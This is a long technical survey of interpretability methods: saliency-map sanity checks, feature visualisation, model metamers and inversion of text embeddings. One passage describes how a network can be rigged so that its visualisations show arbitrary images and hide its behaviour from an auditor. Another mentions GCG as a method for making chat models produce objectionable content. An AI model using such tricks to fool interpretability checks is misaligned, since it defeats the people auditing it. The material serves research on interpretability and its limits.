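People can usually recognise the object in a map from guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, which makes these maps convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but learns nothing that helps with new ones.

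Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser map that uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues note that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network.

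Randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs in the integrated gradients map, so its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the bird in the test photograph remained visible even after many more layers were randomised. For a linear score w·x and a black baseline, the plain gradient at pixel i is w_i and the integrated gradient is w_i x_i. If the weights are random, the plain gradient is noise, but the integrated gradient is a noisy copy of the photograph. Someone judging an integrated gradients map by eye may therefore be seeing mostly the input.

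### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, regardless of the class being explained.

Suppose a layer applies many random filters w to one small image patch y. A filter's ReLU is active only if w·y is positive. The active filters point in many directions, but on average they lean towards y. Guided backpropagation adds them with positive weights only, so everything except y cancels, which reproduces the patch. The plain gradient adds the same filters with both positive and negative weights, which leaves only noise.

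The argument depends on small patches, because the number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. In experiments, 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels were enough to redraw a recognisable cat. When every hidden unit received the whole image, even 4,096 units produced only noise.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard classifier, block many patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation reproduces the rest. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the maps differed far less with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient changed a lot, but the map from guided backpropagation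 stayed almost the same. A guided backpropagation map can therefore show what the convolutional layers let through, but it does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, but a map from a random network may highlight it too. They built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from the map a random network would give. For example, they joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both halves.

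Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example pictures, but it is compatible with the result for VGG-16. A network that learns to ignore baboons may block them in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would then leave them out. Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't answer the criticism from Nie and colleagues, who varied the class within a single network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation tests to rank methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their values vary together, so two maps of unrelated noise count as very dissimilar, which is almost the best possible result on these tests. The tests therefore favour methods that produce noisy maps, such as plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*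 (2021) had found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to randomisation, and suggested that random weights may make the gradients noisier.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising a network's upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, so an accurate map must be dark there both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones.

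The methods were compared by blurring the highest-ranked regions of a photograph and measuring how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, which is evidence that its maps pick out regions the network needs. But blurring mainly destroys edges, which guided backpropagation tends to redraw, so the test may favour it. The objections are a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but a map that stays the same when the class changes cannot explain the choice of class.

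### Softening the backward pass

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose a different change to the backward pass. For a given input, one can write a network's output as a matrix times the input, apart from constant terms:

f(x) = W(x) x.

The matrix W(x) depends on x because the input determines, for example, which ReLUs are active. The pullback of an output direction u, such as one class, is defined as W(x)ᵀu. The gradient also includes the effect of changes in W(x). If x is a single number and W(x) = x, then f(x) = W(x)x = x². At x = 3, the pullback is 3 and the gradient is 6.

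In a network of ReLUs, W(x) stays fixed until some ReLU switches on or off, so the pullback and the gradient are the same. They also share a source of noise. Consider the score

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁).

At (0.01, 1) both terms are active, and the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. At (−0.01, 1) the second term switches off and the derivative jumps to 1, although the score only falls from 1.00 to 0.99. An image network has a huge number of these switches, so neighbouring pixels can get very different gradient values for no visible reason.

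The soft pullback makes the switch gradual, for example by multiplying the signal by Φ(y/τ), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and τ sets how gradually. With τ = 0.6, the value for x₁ is about 0.45 at both points. Satkiewicz and colleagues justify this as an estimate of the average over slightly different inputs. They soften only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. Unlike guided backpropagation, the method keeps negative signals, and it would correctly return 0 for max(0, x) − max(0, x). But it can give a pixel credit through a ReLU that is off, where a very small change to the pixel has no effect on the score.

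They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and PVT, a vision transformer. The table gives three of their five main measures, with the value for the plain gradient first and the value for the soft pullback second. Infidelity is the error in using the map to predict how the score changes when part of the image changes. Focus is how much of the map lies on the target class in a mosaic of photographs, and sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

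| Network | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.3 → 6.0 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.95 → 0.12 |
| VGG-11 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 0.21 |
| PVT | 8.9 → 6.3 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 1.03 → 1.07 |

They also substituted pullbacks for gradients in three other procedures, one of which takes several small steps instead of a single step. Across all procedures, networks and main measures, the substitution improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened them in 7 and was inconclusive in 7. In the convolutional networks, the gains must come from the softening, since the pullback would otherwise equal the gradient. The transformer benefited less consistently: results improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in 5.

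When Satkiewicz and colleagues used repeated steps to raise the score for "ostrich" in photographs without an ostrich, necks, eyes and beaks appeared within ten steps, while ordinary gradients produced mostly noise. The resulting pictures show what the network associates with ostriches, but they aren't evidence that it detected anything ostrich-like in the original photographs.

The repeated steps did worse with pullbacks than with gradients on one measure outside the five main ones, the similarity between maps for two different classes. For ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.21 with pullbacks and 0.002 with gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because classes share visual features, which is plausible. But excessive similarity between classes was also the main fault of guided backpropagation, so anyone using the method to explain a particular prediction should compare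 the map with one for another class. The experiments cover only image classifiers.

### An exact matrix for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies a closely related decomposition to language models. A transformer is not linear between switches as a ReLU network is, so Golden treats three quantities as constants during the backward pass. These are the number by which each normalisation step divides, the attention weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, and the gating part of each layer's activation function. What remains is linear in the input vectors x_i, one per token, and its Jacobian consists of one matrix per token. Together they reproduce the model's final vector:

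y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + J_k⁺x_k.

(The plus sign here marks Golden's "detached" Jacobian, not the pseudoinverse.) The relative error was about one in a million at standard numerical precision for models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The equality holds only for the prompt that supplied the constants. In the example f(x) = x², freezing one factor at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x, which matches f at 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at 4. The ordinary gradient at 3 is 6. Multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9, but it predicts that f rises by 6 between 3 and 4, which is much closer to the true 7 than the frozen function's 3. Golden's matrices therefore describe how the model assembles one output from its input vectors, but they can be a poor guide to what would happen if a word changed.

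Golden breaks each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength, and finds that a few pairs account for most of the matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to tokens such as "most" and "one", and the input directions correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", as well as some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

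The tiny error is weaker evidence than it looks, because some matrix always fits a single input exactly. For any non-zero vector x and any y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, but they omit some of what the model does. For example, Golden holds the attention weights constant, so if "Marin" matters because it makes the model attend to "bridge", the matrices don't attribute that effect to "Marin". The Jacobian lens includes such effects and averages over a thousand prompts, so it describes the model's general tendencies rather than one output.

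### Tracing a forward reading back to the pixels

A gradient can also check a fitted map. Suppose an affine map Wz + b carries the studied model's activation into CLIP's space, and t is CLIP's vector for the phrase "grass". The reading is t·(Wz + b), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

JᵀWᵀt.

This is the calculation from the start of the section with v = Wᵀt. In the cow-on-a-beach example, the gradient of the grass reading is 0.8 times the gradient of z, so it falls entirely on the cow, and we can see the map's mistake without more training data.

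The gradient is less useful without the map. If the gradient highlights the cow's head, the encoder may be responding to the horns, the colour or the outline, and the highlighted pixels alone do not show which. A gradient near zero over the cow is even harder to interpret. The encoder may not respond to the cow, or z may have saturated because the cow is so easy to recognise. Integrated gradients can distinguish these two cases if z is lower for the baseline than for the photograph.

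Noise can make even a clear pattern unreliable, so it helps to repeat the calculation on slightly altered copies of the photograph and average the maps. Satkiewicz and colleagues found that this lowered the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.95 to 0.64 for ResNet-50. But the copies are all close to the original, so the averaged map still describes only small changes.

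## Searching for images that produce a given representation

A researcher can start with an image of random noise, take a small step along the gradient, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat this hundreds of times. This can produce an image whose activation nearly matches a chosen one. The search needs no labels and, in its simplest form, no model besides the one being studied. But because of the network's invariances, many different images can match, and each search returns only one.

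### From noise to a matching image

Let z be the target activation and x the current image. The squared error ‖f(x) − z‖² has the gradient 2Jᵀ(f(x) − z), where J is the Jacobian at x, so each step is

x ← x − 2η Jᵀ( f(x) − z ),

with η setting the size of the step. Only the pixels change, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The result depends on the starting noise as well as the target, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the target is 1. The derivatives with respect to the two pixels are equal, so every step adds the same amount to both. A search that starts from (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and one that starts from (0.1, 0.7) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both results match the target exactly. The target determines the sum of the pixels, but the difference between them is left over from the starting noise because f does not depend on it.

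Adding the penalty (x₁ − x₂)², which favours smooth images, makes every search end at (0.5, 0.5). The results look tidier, but f still contains no information about the difference between the pixels.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them within a normal range. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The plain version adds up the absolute differences, so if brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, the penalty is 1 whether the rise takes one step or ten. This allows sharp edges, but it also left isolated spikes in the pictures. If the differences are squared first, the penalty is 1 for a single jump but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for ten steps of 0.1. This version removed the spikes but also blurred real edges.

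### What the layers of an early classifier keep

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured error as the distance between the activation they wanted and the one they got, divided by the average distance between two photographs' activations. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and was 8.5% for the last layer.

The search produced recognisable images from the convolutional layers, though they were fuzzier for deeper layers. Images from the fully connected layers contained parts similar to those in the original, but arranged differently. For a photograph of a flamingo, some results contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

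The penalty affected how the images looked far more than how closely they matched the target representation. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the error for the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strength for each layer partly by eye, because they wanted images that people could interpret. That is reasonable, but it means a natural-looking result is not evidence that only natural images produce the activation.

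Varying the penalty can help show where a detail comes from. Many of the pictures had large green areas, even when the photograph had none. The researchers attribute the green to the network because the penalty treats all colours alike and the green remained when they weakened the penalty.

They also searched for images that match only part of an activation. AlexNet's early layers have two groups of channels that compute separately. Images matched to one group showed mostly colour, while those matched to the other showed mostly edges and brightness. Nobody had designed the groups to specialise this way, and it would be hard to notice from the activation values alone.

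### Maximising one unit or direction

Instead of matching a whole vector, one can look for an image that gives the highest possible score along a single direction v. This is feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation. Each step is

x ← x + η Jᵀv,

and v can pick out a neuron, a channel or any other direction. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies the method to the units of a sparse autoencoder. There is no target value at which to stop, so the search can raise the score beyond anything a photograph produces.

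Without further measures, the search often produces a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to people. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares such patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The paper follows a 2017 method by Olah and colleagues, which rotates, rescales and crops the image at random after each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image shifts, but a picture of an eye does not. Many methods also search over the strengths of an image's coarse and fine components instead of its pixels, which makes fine patterns easier to suppress. Both measures are priors, although neither appears in the formula as a penalty.

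### Exaggerating what is in a photograph

A feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to most, but not why it responds to a particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, therefore start the search from the photograph x₀ and maximise

v·f(x) − λ ‖ g(x) − g(x₀) ‖,

where g is another layer of the same network and λ sets how closely the result must follow the original. They apply the same random crops to both images. If λ is too small, invented features appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. The choice of g also matters. Measuring the distance in pixels produces faint patterns across the whole image, while measuring it in an early layer concentrates the changes in the places that affect the score.

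Changing an image to raise a class's score can help explain a network's mistakes. One network classified an image of a barber shop as a truck, and raising the "truck" score made the shop's wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck.

But accentuation can add features that the network never detected. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a photograph of an iguana to raise the scores it had lowered most, including the one for "school bus", and the iguana changed substantially. Conversely, a photograph that already shows a feature as strongly as possible would not change at all. They therefore use an attribution map, such as the saliency maps in the previous section, to hide changes in places where the network was not responding to the feature. The final picture also depends on how reliable that map is.

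Satkiewicz and colleagues changed the steps instead of adding a penalty. For each of their three networks, repeated pullbacks scored better on average than the same procedure with gradients on all five main measures, and infidelity was 2.8 to 5.5 times lower. But like accentuation, their method can add features that were never in the image, as with the ostriches in the previous section.

### Searching inside a generator

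In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues made the results look more natural by searching among the inputs of an image generator G. The search adjusts y to maximise

v · f( G(y) ),

with the gradient passing back through both networks. It can only return pictures that G is able to draw.

In the two-pixel example, suppose G can only draw images in which the second pixel is twice as bright as the first. Every search for a sum of 1 then ends at (1/3, 2/3), so restarting from different noise no longer reveals that f ignores the difference between the pixels. A detail that appears in every result could therefore come from either f or G. Hamblin and colleagues avoid generators so that their explanations depend only on the studied model, although their crops and penalties also affect the images.

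*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises both kinds of prior. Hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network, and methods that guide a diffusion model with a text prompt lose information when they turn an image into words. The paper proposes EnergyDPS, which it describes as lossless. This method might keep more of the information in the activation, but it still needs a prior to fill in whatever the activation doesn't specify.

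### Matching images that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately left out the prior. They wanted to know whether networks ignore the same differences as people do, and a prior could make the generated images recognisable for reasons unrelated to the network. Each image, called a model metamer, produces nearly the same activation as a photograph at some layer. The term comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person.

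Each search started from noise, and the result was kept only if it passed two checks. On three measures, its activation had to match the photograph's far better than the activations of random pairs of training images match each other. The network also had to put both images in the same class. People then sorted each image into one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

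In one experiment, 22 people saw metamers from five standard classifiers, and in another, 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy came close to chance at the latest layers, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers about as well as the original photographs. Results were similar for self-supervised networks and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Twenty people who tried to identify a word out of 793 were also unable to recognise metamers from the late layers of two speech-recognition networks.

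Noise that means nothing to a person can therefore produce the same late activation as an ordinary photograph. The network may still retain the information that distinguishes one ordinary photograph from another.

The invariances are also largely specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and people generally did better on metamers that other networks recognised more often. Each person may also have their own invariances, but searching for human metamers in the same way would require access to all the activity and connections in someone's brain. *MAME* explores metamers using people's perceptual judgements instead. Feather and colleagues argue that such individual invariances are not inevitable, because some changes to a network's design or training greatly reduce them.

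### Why adversarial training makes the images clearer

Adversarial training is one of these changes. At each training step, a search finds a small alteration of the image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. Metamers from networks trained this way were much easier for people to recognise. Training with random alterations of the same size did not help.

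A small example suggests why. Suppose

z = a + 10b,

where a is the amount of a visible shape and b the amount of a faint texture that people cannot see. A search for z = 1 that starts from a = b = 0 moves ten times as far in b as in a, and ends at about a = 0.01 and b = 0.10. The match is perfect, but the picture shows almost none of the shape. Adversarial training would punish the large weight on b, because adding just 0.1 of an invisible texture changes z by 1. If training reduces that weight from 10 to 0.1, the same search ends at about a = 0.99 and b = 0.10, and the shape is plainly visible.

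This also changes which edits to an image leave the network's response the same. Before training, adding 0.1 units of the texture would compensate for removing one unit of the shape. After training, compensating for the same loss would take ten units of texture, which would probably be visible.

Resistance to adversarial examples does not fully explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet with similar resistance. One filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other begins with a fixed stage modelled on the visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in its middle layers.

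Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late layers were harder to recognise than photographs. A penalty improves the pictures without changing the network, so clear pictures from an ordinary network may make its invariances seem more like ours than they are.

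### Whether the pictures help people predict a response

If feature visualisations explain a unit, they should help people predict what it will respond to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of the image classifier Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the channel, where chance is 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs.

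When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, they scored 65% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants. Choosing channels with especially clear visualisations made little difference, so an unlucky selection of channels does not explain the result.

The task may favour photographs, because the new images were also photographs and participants could look for similar scenes. Synthetic images are supposed to be better at separating the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always show the rest of the face, so it is hard to tell from them whether a channel responds to the eye or to the face.

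Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that should make use of this strength. They made two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place, and participants chose the version that activated the channel more. In the online experiment, which recruited 323 people, accuracy was about 67% with synthetic reference images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Accuracy was 60% without any reference images, presumably because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters.

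Synthetic images were therefore about as useful as photographs here, and the measured benefit of either was only about seven percentage points. Both studies tested the same network and the same visualisation method, so a newer method might do better.

Hamblin and colleagues tested accentuation on a harder case. They chose photographs that strongly activate a unit but differ, in the network's own representation, from the photographs that activate it most. Participants had to predict the unit's response to images similar to the chosen one. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the most strongly activating photographs and 58.4% with accentuations. Hamblin and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement, but each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the advantage of accentuations over photographs is far from certain.

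Another test is to measure how people's brains respond to the images. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a network's activations to predict people's fMRI responses, then searches for images that maximise the predictions. The paper reports that the method can influence real responses across the visual system. An image that only exploited a quirk of the network would be unlikely to do that.

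### Visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They began with two units of Inception V1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to return 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualisation search. This is easy because the search starts from noise, and its images never look much like photographs. They then built a new unit that works like this:

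A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. Take k = 100, D = 2 and F = 5. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is 0 and A is 5, the same as F. During a visualisation search, E is 0, the second term is 0 and A is 2, the same as D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could make the visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The manipulation might not work on a search that starts from a photograph, like Hamblin and colleagues', because E would return 1 at first. But someone determined to deceive could also train E on accentuated photographs.

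A second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the method adds units that switch on only above the highest level observed for photographs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualisations look nearly identical without changing accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide from an outside auditor what a network does.

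Even a network without deliberate tricks may process visualisations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that visualisations and photographs of the same class produce in each layer of an unmodified Inception V1. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in later layers.

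Hamblin and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that accentuated photographs were, on average, more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. This is partly because the method starts from a real photograph and penalises changes in an intermediate layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that passing the test does not make a visualisation trustworthy, though failing it is a reason for doubt.

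Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that even a perfect search finds only where a function is highest or lowest, which is little help in predicting its values elsewhere. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. They prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points cannot guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

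The proof concerns the worst case, and Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted responses well above chance. Networks trained on photographs are probably more regular than that worst case. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always also looking at real photographs that activate the unit.

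## Finding text that produces a given representation

Searching for an image works because a pixel's brightness can change by any small amount. A prompt can't be adjusted this way, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Methods for text therefore try whole tokens or train another model to guess the text. One advantage of text is that there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and under fairly mild assumptions a language model gives each of them a different hidden state.

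### Points between words

A transformer's calculations are smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the input tokens' vectors, called embeddings, to produce a given representation. However, the resulting vectors usually don't match the embedding of any token.

Suppose embeddings have two entries, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and we want to maximise the score 4e₁e₂. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has the highest score on the line between the two words, 1, but both words score 0, so rounding to the nearest word loses everything gained by the search. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that a 2018 attempt of this kind on the language model BERT ran into the same problem.

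*Sentence Representation with Language Models*, a blog post, tries to recover a sentence from GPT-2's output. The search starts from random embeddings, adjusts them until the model's output is close to the output for the original sentence, and then converts each embedding to a token. With a single untrained layer, enough steps recovered "The sky is blue." With two untrained layers, one result was "The sky is tragedies." With a single trained layer, the tokens were gibberish even when the outputs matched closely. The post concludes that trained models can't distinguish gibberish from language. However, the search matched the output using embeddings that fall between those of real tokens, so the tokens they were converted to might not produce the same output.

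### Proposing and checking substitutions

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chat models produce objectionable content, uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. If w_a and w_b are the embeddings of two tokens, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at some position, then replacing a with b there changes the score by about

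(w_b − w_a) · g.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG randomly picks substitutions from those with the best estimates, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one.

Running the model is essential because swapping a token is not a small change. At "cat" in the example, g is (0, 4), so the estimated increase in score from switching to "dog" is 4, but the actual increase is 0. If "kitten" is at (0.6, 0.5), its estimate is 2 and its true score is 1.2. The gradient ranks "dog" first, and only running the model shows that "kitten" is better.

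Prompts found this way are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a fluency penalty and maximise

f(t) − λ · (average of −log p(next token | tokens before it)),

where f is the activation for prompt t, p is a language model's probability, and the average, called cross-entropy, is high for unlikely text. The best λ varies from case to case. A prompt with an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 8 beats one with 7 and 4 when λ is 0.1 (7.2 against 6.6), but loses when λ is 1 (0 against 3). Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ, so the user can choose between fluent prompts and strongly activating ones afterwards.

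A search for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron was run on Pythia-12B, an open-weight language model. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responded strongly to odd combinations such as "for EX'd example", which would be very hard to find in ordinary text. The search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens, using text with a cross-entropy close to the average for real text of the same length.

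But many prompts unrelated to examples also activated the neuron, at levels up to 5, and a search for the maximum skips most of them. The search can also fail completely. Over sixty runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run might have missed the connection with examples. A neuron in layer 3 remained hard to interpret even though the search activated it more strongly than any dataset example did.

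### Whether fluency helps

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared several search methods on 486 units of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Their method first builds prompts from tokens that the model considers likely. It then alternates between substitutions based on the gradient and ones based on the model's predictions, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on the same prompt. It produced a higher activation than GCG for 70% of the units and than EPO for 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO, which also optimizes for fluency, because the score counted only activation.

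The gradient only weakly predicted which substitutions would raise the activation. Among GCG's proposals, those that raised it were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains were more common near the top. The gradient also underestimated many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

Three people, one of them an author, then rated how clearly the prompts for 60 units showed what each unit responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG. Apparently, a strange string that contains the right pattern can be more useful than a readable sentence with only a trace of it. The raters also saw dataset examples and a written explanation of each unit, so someone who had only the strings might find them harder to interpret.

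Some successors to EPO use another model to make the text more readable. Cardoso and colleagues describe two 2025 methods by Graham and colleagues. One regularly asks a large language model for variations on the current prompts. The other freezes the tokens with the highest activations and has a second model rewrite the text around them. The results probably read better, but the rewritten words come partly from the second model's prior.

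### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

A trained inverter learns from many texts what kind of text produces a given vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called vec2text. It works on text encoders like those in search systems, which give each passage a single vector. The method needs the encoder's outputs but not its weights or gradients.

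A first model takes the target vector e and generates a guess at the text. The encoder turns this guess into a vector ê. A second model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the guess, and generates a better guess. The encoding and correction steps then repeat. In an example from the paper, the first guess about the painter Nabo Gass had the wrong birthday, year and town, and a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second had the right year and a similarity of 0.99 but the wrong day and town, and the fourth was exactly right.

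The table shows how often the method recovered the whole text. For the final column, the method ran 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidates at each round and choosing between them by how close their vectors were to the target.

| Encoder | Average length in tokens | Exact after first guess | Exact after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open weights) | 32 | 0% | 92% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 61% |
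| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 8% |

Even in the 81-token texts, most of the words were right. One wrong word spoils an exact match, so exact recovery falls quickly with length. If each token were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, 72% of 32-token texts would be recovered exactly (0.99³²), but only 44% of 81-token texts.

Most of the improvement depends on re-embedding the guesses. In a separate test, a corrector that received the vector of its latest guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a corrector without this feedback recovered 4%. Starting from random tokens instead of the first model's guess made almost no difference after 20 rounds. Both results suggest that the recovered text comes largely from the target vector.

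Newer commercial encoders are also vulnerable to inversion. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. Ignoring capitalisation, it recovered 47% of health-related instructions, 25% of general instructions, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets. They suggest that repetitive phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier to recover. They did not run the inverter on vectors from the wrong texts, so it is unclear how much it could have guessed from knowing what such questions look like.

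### Odd strings and likely sentences

Token search and trained inverters tend to make opposite mistakes. A search without a fluency penalty can return a string that nobody would write but that produces the required activation. Such a string is informative about the model, like the unrecognisable images that match a photograph's activation, but it may have little to do with the text that originally produced the activation. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes searches for prompts that have the same effect on a model's output as a given prompt. The results were often unintelligible. Adding a fluency penalty made them more readable, but also made their effect less similar to that of the original prompt.

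An inverter instead tends to produce text like its training data. Suppose it can't distinguish the vectors for "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Sunday", and the first sentence appears nine times as often in its training texts. If it always outputs the more likely sentence, it will be right 90% of the time on similar texts, but it will miss every Sunday meeting, and readers won't be able to detect the mistake from the wording.

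An inverter can recover much of a clinical note and still get details wrong. Morris and colleagues tested notes in which fake names replaced the patients' names. Their method recovered 89% of full names, compared with 11% for its first guess alone, and it could hardly have got so many right from a prior. But in one note it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson", which looks just as much like a name. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study of vec2text, defines the goal as recovering text approximately equal to the original. That standard is sensible for privacy, since a nearly correct medical note can do plenty of harm, but an interpretation may depend on the detail that is wrong.

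Re-embedding the recovered text is a good check, but a high similarity doesn't prove that the text is correct. The guess with the wrong birthday and birthplace for Nabo Gass already scored 0.99. Small differences between vectors carry much of the information about exact wording. This may be why adding a little random noise cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while reducing search quality by only about 2%. An inverter trained on noisy vectors might do better.

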